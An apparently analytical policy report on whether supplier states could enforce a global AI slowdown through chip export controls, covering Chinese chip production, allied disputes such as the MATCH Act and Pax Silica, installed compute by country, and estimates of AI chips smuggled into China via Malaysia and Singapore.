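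These totals don't reflect how hard Huawei's chips are to use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, named unreliable software and large-scale chip manufacturing as China's two main bottlenecks. It predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for several years but would train on domestic ones, at extra cost, when they had to. A slowdown would also give engineers time to fix the software.

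By 2030 the totals could be far larger. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI supposes that China's memory makers process two million DRAM wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, at least half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* projects faster progress, with China reaching the newest generation of HBM by 2028. The consultancy cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which grew nearly fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025. That growth is weak evidence of independence, because many of the chips sold in those years contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

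Epoch AI has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. Its study traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a crisis in Taiwan and a split between the US and Chinese economies. It measures how much a cut-off would hurt a country, which is relevant to whether the government would give in, but it does not measure how much AI training the country could still do.

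### When suppliers have acted together

The longest-lasting export refusal concerns EUV machines. Since 2019, the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to ship them to China, through several changes of government in The Hague and Washington.

Other controls came later, and countries adopted them at different times. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect nine months later, in July 2023, and Dutch licensing of the more advanced DUV machines began eleven months after the US restrictions, in September. Japan acted after equipment sales to China surged, according to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026). Some politicians and business leaders in Tokyo worried that Beijing would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose important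 customers.

Chinese firms had warning of the American controls on HBM and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, shortly before the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stock to run out during 2026, so stockpiling delayed the effect of the controls by more than a year.

Huawei also got processors from Taiwan despite the rules, buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls the arrangement TSMC's "secret pipeline to China". In June 2025, Taiwan began requiring its exporters to get a licence before supplying Huawei or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

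South Korea's participation has been less voluntary. The American controls of December 2024 covered HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung because both companies use American technology to make it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a further American rule, from November 2026, that made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rules like these can stop a sale without the other government's consent. But they depend entirely on the American government's willingness to enforce them, so they are a poor basis for a slowdown that has to survive changes in American policy.

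The allies' lists of controlled tools still do not match. To connect stacked layers of circuits, chipmakers must etch deep holes through the silicon. Epoch AI finds that controls cover the etching machines of the American firm Lam Research but not those of Japan's Tokyo Electron. If chipmakers can use the Japanese machines instead, the American restriction achieves little while those machines remain on sale.

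Most of the tools for bonding chip layers together face no controls. Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers this way, first in phone chips and from 2030 in its AI chips. The main suppliers of bonding tools include EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers provided roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year. Closing this route would require adding Austria, which few discussions of chip controls mention, to the supplier states.

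### The dispute over ASML and the Pax Silica declaration

In 2026 the Dutch and American governments argued in public about how far the controls should go. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones or face American restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The bill covers immersion DUV machines, the best machines ASML can still sell to some Chinese customers.

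The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. This may be its most important part for a slowdown, because SMIC makes Huawei's chips on DUV machines it already has, and a ban on new sales would leave those running. Without spare parts and visits from ASML engineers, the machines would presumably work less and less well. How fast output would fall depends on the stock of parts and how much maintenance Chinese engineers can do themselves.

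In November 2026, the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's exports, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It said partners should not treat each other this way (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On November 26, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Members of Congress want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill in December, and the Dutch cabinet is preparing for the act to pass.

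During this dispute, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration by supplier states on building supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals without China. Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) reports that it joined alongside the European Union, Germany and Greece at a summit in Washington on June 23, 2026. Sjoerdsma was in Washington the same week to lobby against the export bill and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

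Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates were already members of Pax Silica. In May, Taiwan was a non-signatory partner, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026). Nearly every state in the supply chain outside China therefore now belongs to the group.

Pax Silica obliges its members to do very little. According to a text quoted in Paulic's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the European Union free to make its own rules. Its purpose also conflicts with a slowdown. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a commitment to advance AI and secure the supply of chips. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that critics of European membership fear it will tie Europe to export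 controls that Washington defines. Supplier states could use Pax Silica to negotiate a cut-off, but they have not agreed to one.

The Dutch position suggests that supplier states might accept a cut-off more readily if they helped to design it. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China for seven years while resisting an American attempt to decide what else ASML may sell. The Dutch government would find it easier to defend a slowdown that also restricted American companies than a measure that mainly protects the American lead. No government has yet had to decide whether to join such a slowdown, which would cost much more than the existing export controls.

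### What a cut-off would cost the supplier states

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Quell gives ASML's third-quarter sales as a record €11.7 billion, so China's share would be about €2.3 billion a quarter at that level. ASML could lose its Chinese sales and still grow, because demand for AI chips elsewhere is so strong.

A halt to all new AI chips would remove that demand as well. Bernstein estimates that South Korea's two memory makers sold $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter alone. AI has also pushed up the price of ordinary memory. 凤凰网 reports that total DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion that quarter, almost five times as much as a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. Governments that joined a worldwide halt would at least not lose the business to foreign competitors, as they would if they refused to supply China alone. But the loss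 would fall on some of their largest companies, and Park argues that today's allied controls on China will not last unless the United States makes up for their uneven costs. That argument applies with more force to a halt.

China can raise the cost of making chips. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs and provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In response to American controls, China stopped shipping rare earths and magnets to the United States. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart these shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Since 2023 China has also required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

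In December 2025 the United States loosened its controls further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. Before that, it had spent three years persuading its allies to refuse sales to China. A commentary by the London research institute Chatham House says that Washington's reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The reversals also give an ally good reason to doubt that giving up its own sales will achieve anything.

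If China joined the slowdown, it could use its hold on rare earths to help enforce a worldwide halt by withholding them from any state that tried to build a chip industry outside the agreement.

### How long a cut-off could hold

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, for three reasons. Smugglers get around the controls. Developers can improve models through better algorithms instead of more chips. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, which often requires only small models.

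The last reason has little bearing on a slowdown, which aims to delay the most capable models and can leave ordinary use alone. Smuggling and more efficient training matter more, because both reduce the number of chips a holdout must get from a willing supplier. Chatham House recommends supplementing chip controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who uses models and rented computing, since a developer would find it harder to evade all of these at once. Those measures would also need the cooperation of host states.

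Defenders of chip controls reply that a country shut out of the supply chain would need a decade or more to rebuild it. The history of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography supports them. ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019, even with help from suppliers in several countries. China knows the method works, which should save it some time. Even so, Epoch AI does not expect Chinese substitutes for the restricted lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will be unable to move beyond a 5-nanometre process before then.

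China would probably need about a decade to match the best chips in the world, but it would need much less time to supply a training run of a fixed size. TSMC made the H100 on a process in the 5-nanometre family, only slightly ahead of what SMIC can do now. The reference run would take about 290,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which would cost around $6 billion at $20,000 each, a price Epoch AI considers reasonable. Poor software would raise the number of chips needed, but Huawei plans to make more than a million of them in 2026.

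Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It forecasts that strict enforcement of American controls would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times to 12 times. With strict enforcement, the advantage in 2030 could be as high as 17 times or as low as five times, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production. The low estimate is below the six times forecast for 2027 without stricter enforcement.

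Supplier states, including China, could therefore hold back a country with no chip industry as long as they all refused to sell it chips. The other suppliers could keep China well below the United States until about 2030, but they probably could not keep it below the scale of the reference run for even two years, because by 2028 its own factories could supply several such runs a year. A slowdown that capped training at that level would soon need China's consent, even if all the other suppliers cooperated.

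Installed chips would keep running after a cut-off, so a cut-off would be more effective the earlier it began. The compute in newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's total stock of AI compute will also double about every nine months. Japan took about that long to follow the American controls of 2022. If the supplier states took as long to agree on a halt, they would have about twice as much compute to account for when it began.

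## Which countries already hold enough chips

Refusing to sell a country more chips does not shut down the ones already installed there, so a limit on training runs must also cover every country with enough chips on its territory to exceed the limit.

The United States and China hold most installed chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives the world's stock as 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the other countries' share would be about 3.1 million, or 21 times the 145,000 needed to complete the reference run in a hundred days.

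The total is already out of date. Epoch AI estimated it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*) and around 20 million in May (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*). If the rest of the world received 18% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, it would gain about four million from Nvidia alone, more than it had before.

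### How far to trust the shares

The estimate combines worldwide customs records with domestic production figures, so it can count chips whose owners disclose nothing, but it inherits the errors in the customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who trusted Malaysia's figures would wrongly count $3.2 billion of China's servers as Malaysia's. That is 64,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, nearly half of what the reference run requires.

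An older method adds up known clusters, which are groups of chips that work together at one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used this method and gave the United States 75% of the total and China 15%, but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also worked from lists of clusters, and they treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

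If the older shares were right, the rest of the world would hold about 10%, or 1.7 million of the AI Index's 17.1 million, which is still enough for about 12 reference runs at once. The choice of method therefore matters little for the group as a whole, but it matters a great deal for a single country, because a country needs less than 1% of the world's stock to pass the 145,000 required for one run.

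The 18% is also spread unevenly. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres suitable for advanced AI development, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The 3.1 million chips are enough for at most 21 states outside the United States and China to hold 145,000 each. The real number must be much lower, because some countries hold many more chips than others.

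### What a patient holdout needs

The reference run takes about 14.5 million H100-days, where one H100-day is the work an H100 does in a day. A holdout that trains for longer needs fewer chips, as the table shows.

| Time available | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 17.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 0.85% |
| Six months | 80,000 | 0.46% |
| One year | 40,000 | 0.23% |
| Two years | 20,000 | 0.12% |

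A country's total chip count overstates what its government could use for a training run. The chips belong to many owners, are spread across many buildings and are mostly in use by customers, while a training run needs chips with fast connections between them. A government in a hurry could requisition chips or move them to one site, but it would have to pay the owners or overcome their opposition.

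Large sites hold much of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 44% of the total at 86 sites in September 2026. Even if the world's stock was still 20 million H100-equivalents, those sites held about 100,000 each on average. Inspectors could watch nearly half of the world's compute by visiting those 86 sites. The rest would take much more work to inspect, and the table suggests that a two-year slowdown would have to cover it too.

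### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Gulf governments have announced enormous AI projects, and readers can easily mistake these plans for working chips. Rankings that count planned sites along with working ones can put the Emirates at 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had in May 2026.

American export licences are a better guide to how many chips the two countries could have installed. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting conditions. Microsoft said the same month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates and had licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400.

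The number of chips a planned site could hold can be estimated from its power capacity, using a working site as a guide. In December 2025, OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The table counts a GB200 or GB300 as 2.5 H100s and an A100 as just under a third of an H100.

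| Project | Status | H100-equivalents | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the Emirates | Installed or licensed by late 2025 | 26,000 | 18 months |
| G42 | Licensed in November 2025 | 88,000 | 5½ months |
| Humain | Licensed in November 2025 | 88,000 | 5½ months |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Planned for 2026 | 250,000 | 2 months |
| Data centre for xAI and Humain, 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 | 625,000 | 3 weeks |
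| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | Announced in May 2025 | 1.25 million | 12 days |

Adding the rows together could count the same chips twice, because G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, and its licensed chips may be meant for that site. The licences are also upper limits, and a licensed chip may take months to arrive and begin operating.

Under the licences of late 2025 alone, the Emirates could have about 114,000 H100-equivalents. That is fewer than the 145,000 needed to complete the reference run in a hundred days, but enough to complete it in a little over four months. Saudi Arabia could complete it in less than six months with the chips allowed by its single licence. Both countries therefore matter to any slowdown meant to last a year, even if none of the larger projects opens. Once the first part of Stargate UAE is running, the Emirates will be able to complete the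 run within a hundred days at that site alone.

The United States has considerable power over how many more chips other countries can get. It extended its chip export licensing to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other countries in 2023, as Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, recounts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Washington had reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. If an American government wanted to slow AI, it could stop issuing licences, but the chips the Emirates already had by then might be enough.

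The 2026 war between the United States and Iran slowed this build-up, though it is unclear by how much. The war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover.

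Their financial model compares a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Before the war, the Emirates ranked first because large projects there took only about 22 months from approval to running chips. If the war added six months, its returns would fall 1.7% below those in the United States. If a longer war added a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would drop to sixth place, 7.8% behind. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the worldwide build-up, though it could slow data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

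A year's delay would bring the Emirates' building time to 34 months, the same as Britain's. That might keep the larger Gulf projects from mattering during a short slowdown, but it would make much less difference to a five-year one.

### Malaysia, India, Japan and South Korea

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country lacks proper records of the customers importing AI chips and has asked Washington for their names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the country has 117 approved data centre projects. That count doesn't show how many chips Malaysia holds, because an approved project may have none or tens of thousands.

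This is a problem for a treaty that relies on each host to count its own chips. Malaysia could sign in good faith and still not know whether it was complying. American exporters may know more about the country's chips than Malaysian officials do, so Malaysia's membership would be much more useful if the United States shared its records.

India's chips are better documented publicly, but fewer are known to be in any one place. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that offers subsidised computing, counted about 38,000 chips in 2025, a mix of models spread among several companies. If all of them matched an H100 and could work as a single cluster, they would complete the reference run in a little over a year. In October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, which could hold over a million H100-equivalents, but those chips would belong to an American company.

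India's progress may also be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start running a 100-megawatt data centre there. They estimate that India would rise from fifth to second in their ranking if it could build a year faster.

Japan had only a marginal share of the world's known AI clusters in Epoch AI's May 2025 count. Its public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has about 6,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. ABCI 3.0 would need more than six years for the reference run. Private companies in Japan also have chips, so the country's total is certainly higher.

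As of June 2026, South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If those are all recent models, they amount to about 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the hundred-day requirement. South Korea is therefore likely to become an important host, but a large project there takes about 40 months from approval to operation.

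A country needs little more than money and access to chips to join this group. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in AI computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because chips account for most of the cost and sell at similar prices everywhere. Lokshin concludes that cheap electricity rarely makes a poor country a successful exporter of computing, because foreign buyers also want enforceable data rules, stable regulation and reliable power contracts.

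Those barriers protect a slowdown less than they might seem to. A government training its own model would not need to attract foreign customers, and a developer looking for somewhere to continue restricted work would accept poor regulation if the alternative was to stop.

### Europe

The European Union hosted less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site that Anthropic and Amazon use. That is little reassurance for a slowdown, though, because a fifth of New Carlisle's computing power is enough for the reference run.

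Germany could already complete the reference run on JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia processors of the H100's generation. The run would take about 20 months if the machine did nothing else. A government would have to take the machine away from its scientific users for all that time, and few would do so openly if they had signed an agreement. But if Germany stayed out of the agreement, it would need no new chips to exceed a cap at this level within two years.

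The European Commission also wants to support AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, equivalent to 250,000 H100s if the chips match the GB200. One gigafactory would be enough to complete the reference run in two months. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, but a year later nobody had begun construction.

Data centres are slow to build in Europe, which could give a slowdown some time before new sites there open. A large one takes about 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States, so a German project approved on the first day of a slowdown would not be ready for about three and a half years. These estimates leave out some of the early planning and land permits, and they vary widely between projects. They are for a 100-megawatt site, which at Abilene's density would hold about 125,000 H100-equivalents, nearly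 enough to complete the reference run in a hundred days.

### Chips abroad that American companies own

Five large American companies, including Microsoft and Google, owned 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. American law already reaches some of the compute abroad because these companies own it.

That figure is almost identical to the 72% located in the United States, but it measures ownership rather than location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips wherever they are, and notes that the large American cloud companies often build abroad. It leaves out chips smuggled into China. The chips inside the United States include many that belong to other companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

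Together, the two figures can be used to estimate how much compute the five companies own abroad. If other owners have 10% of the world's compute inside the United States, the five companies would have the remaining 62% there. Since they own 71% of the world's compute, the other 9% would have to be in foreign countries, which is half of the compute outside the United States and China. If other owners had only 5% in the United States, the five would have 4% abroad. These estimates are approximate because the two datasets cover different chips and periods.

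Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where companies have their headquarters with where they operate, and warn that neither connection alone establishes government control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the 137 AI supply chain positions identified in the report, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four located on its territory.

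Two governments have power over an American-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi. The US government can order Microsoft to stop a training run there, and Microsoft can cut off a customer remotely from the United States. But the Emirates control the land, the power supply and the police. If they seized the building, they would lose Microsoft's engineers, its software and any hope of buying more American chips, though the chips they seized would still work. American ownership is therefore probably enough to bring the chips in a friendly host country under a slowdown, and much less dependable if the host is determined to build a frontier model.

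American law also applies to chips that foreigners own. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It also covers later changes of use, so a company that bought chips for its own purposes needs a licence before it starts serving large Chinese customers with them. According to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

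The rule depends on who uses the chips, so it would not stop an Emirati company from training a frontier model for itself. To enforce a training-compute cap abroad, the United States would need a new rule limiting the size of training runs. That new rule might face legal challenges, since Morrison Foerster already calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable.

The penalties are another weakness. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the export control system. The owner of an existing data centre that serves Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future chips. Such threats work well on countries that hope to keep buying chips. If a slowdown stopped the production of new AI chips, the United States would have none to withhold, and host countries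 could lose interest in complying.

### The American list of trusted hosts

The United States once drew up its own list of countries that it would trust with large numbers of AI chips. The Biden administration published it on January 15, 2025, as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three tiers:

- The first tier could import chips almost freely. It consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
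- Most other countries were in the middle tier, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Singapore and Brazil. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or 100,000 if its government made a security agreement with Washington. Approved companies could exceed the national limit.
- The last tier contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could get almost none.

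A middle-tier country limited to 50,000 H100s could still have completed the reference run in about nine and a half months. Three such countries that pooled their chips could have finished it in a little over three months.

The exception for approved companies was much larger. An American cloud company could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-tier country. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, it could have put 350,000 in the Emirates alone. Under the framework, control of those chips depended on the company.

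The list has an obvious gap as a guide to who must join a slowdown. It was meant to keep chips away from China, so it placed no limit on the countries that Washington trusted most not to resell them, even if those countries might use the chips for frontier development themselves. They include France, Britain and South Korea, three of the most likely places for that development to continue if the United States and China stopped.

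The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. Exporters again need licences for three groups of countries, which include China, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence wherever they operate, as the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

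The new system has no general limit on how many chips a country may hold. American officials decide case by case, so they could approve 145,000 H100-equivalents for a Gulf state in one licence or refuse them all. If the American government wanted to support a slowdown, it could use this system to hold a country at its present level without negotiating a new treaty, but it could restrict only chips that had not yet arrived.

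### What the middle powers could do together

Researchers at Oxford have argued that middle powers (states other than the United States and China with substantial economic or technological influence) could pool enough compute to train frontier models. The number of chips is large enough for this. If the rest of the world has 3.1 million H100-equivalents, the reference run would use fewer than one in 20 of them for a hundred days. If American companies own half of the 3.1 million and the US government keeps those out of the project, the run would use about one in ten of the remaining chips.

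Chips scattered over a dozen countries would be awkward to use together, but the coalition could bring them to one place. The run needs only about 58,000 GB200s, and at Abilene's density a site of roughly 120 megawatts could house them. But moving American chips across a border may require an American licence. A coalition that moved them without a required licence would be cut off from further supplies, so it would have to be confident that it already had enough chips.

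The coalition might need more chips than the reference run would use. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need twice as many, and the coalition would also need compute for experiments. If the experiments took nine times as much compute as the reference run, the coalition would need almost half of the 3.1 million chips for a hundred days, or one in 20 of them for nearly three years.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to pool their sites, power supplies, money and supply chains, but their coalition includes the United States. Without American chips and companies, the other members would start with much less. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known major concentrations of working AI chips, and the gigawatt-scale projects in Australia and France will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. During a slowdown, those projects could still be enough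 to reach the level at which the leading companies had stopped.

A pause of a few months by the United States and China could probably exclude the middle powers, provided that Washington kept control of American-owned chips abroad. For a pause of one or two years, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Germany would each need to accept limits on their existing or licensed chips, and so would any group of other European or Asian states that might combine their chips. South Korea would become harder to leave out as its planned sites opened. Malaysia would need to find out what chips it has before anyone could say whether a pause would need to include it.

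## Smuggled chips and computing rented across borders

A country with no AI developer and few chips of its own can still matter to a slowdown. Chips may pass through its ports on their way to a holdout, or a foreign developer may rent the chips in its data centres. The best evidence of both comes from China, whose companies have obtained large amounts of American computing power despite the export controls that began in October 2022.

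### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

The reference run needs 145,000 H100-equivalents for a hundred days, so 660,000 working together could finish it in about three weeks. But they do not work together. Reporters in China found dozens of sellers, many of whom handled a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. If a hundred buyers split the 660,000 equally, each would need six years to finish the run.

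Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It estimated how many chips were diverted from legitimate trade and, separately, how many entered the Chinese market. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should be similar.

The first estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, a rate based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

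The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an amount for buyers who import their own. This gives about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two middle figures differ by about a third, and each is well inside the other's range. But each range spans roughly a factor of ten, so the estimates could overlap even if one were badly wrong. The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which reduces errors only to the extent that the estimates do not share them.

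Two earlier estimates were lower, though within Epoch AI's range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three sources provide less support than three independent studies would, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its second estimate on the CNAS method.

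Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 to 480,000 for 2025. Part of the increase came after the United States tightened export controls in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable. A slowdown that blocked more legal sales would presumably do the same for as long as factories kept making chips. If production stopped, smugglers could move only chips that someone already owned, so the countries to watch would be those with large installed stocks.

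### The countries along the route

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The alleged route ran through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the total did.

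The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed is Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with purchases of $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most of them seem to be newer models. These chips may not have gone to China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list.

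Singapore also appears in a separate case. CNAS reports that the authorities there arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain why China's figure is larger. China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but exporters in Malaysia have good reason to hide where the chips are going.

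The servers in the Supermicro case were worth about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than the reference run requires. The lower figure of 64,000 is based on a price that includes a data centre, whereas customs officers record only the servers.

Even so, these statistics don't show whether the servers contained AI chips, since ordinary servers cross the same border. Importing countries also usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a legal shipment that stopped in a third country could produce the same mismatch. We also can't add the 180,000 to Epoch AI's 660,000, which may already include many of the same machines. If every missing server held smuggled AI chips, Malaysia would account for about a quarter of the 660,000, and most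 of the smuggling would have gone by other routes.

Malaysia has started to police the chip trade. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export American high-performance chips or move them through the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026 its customs service seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Malaysia later intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

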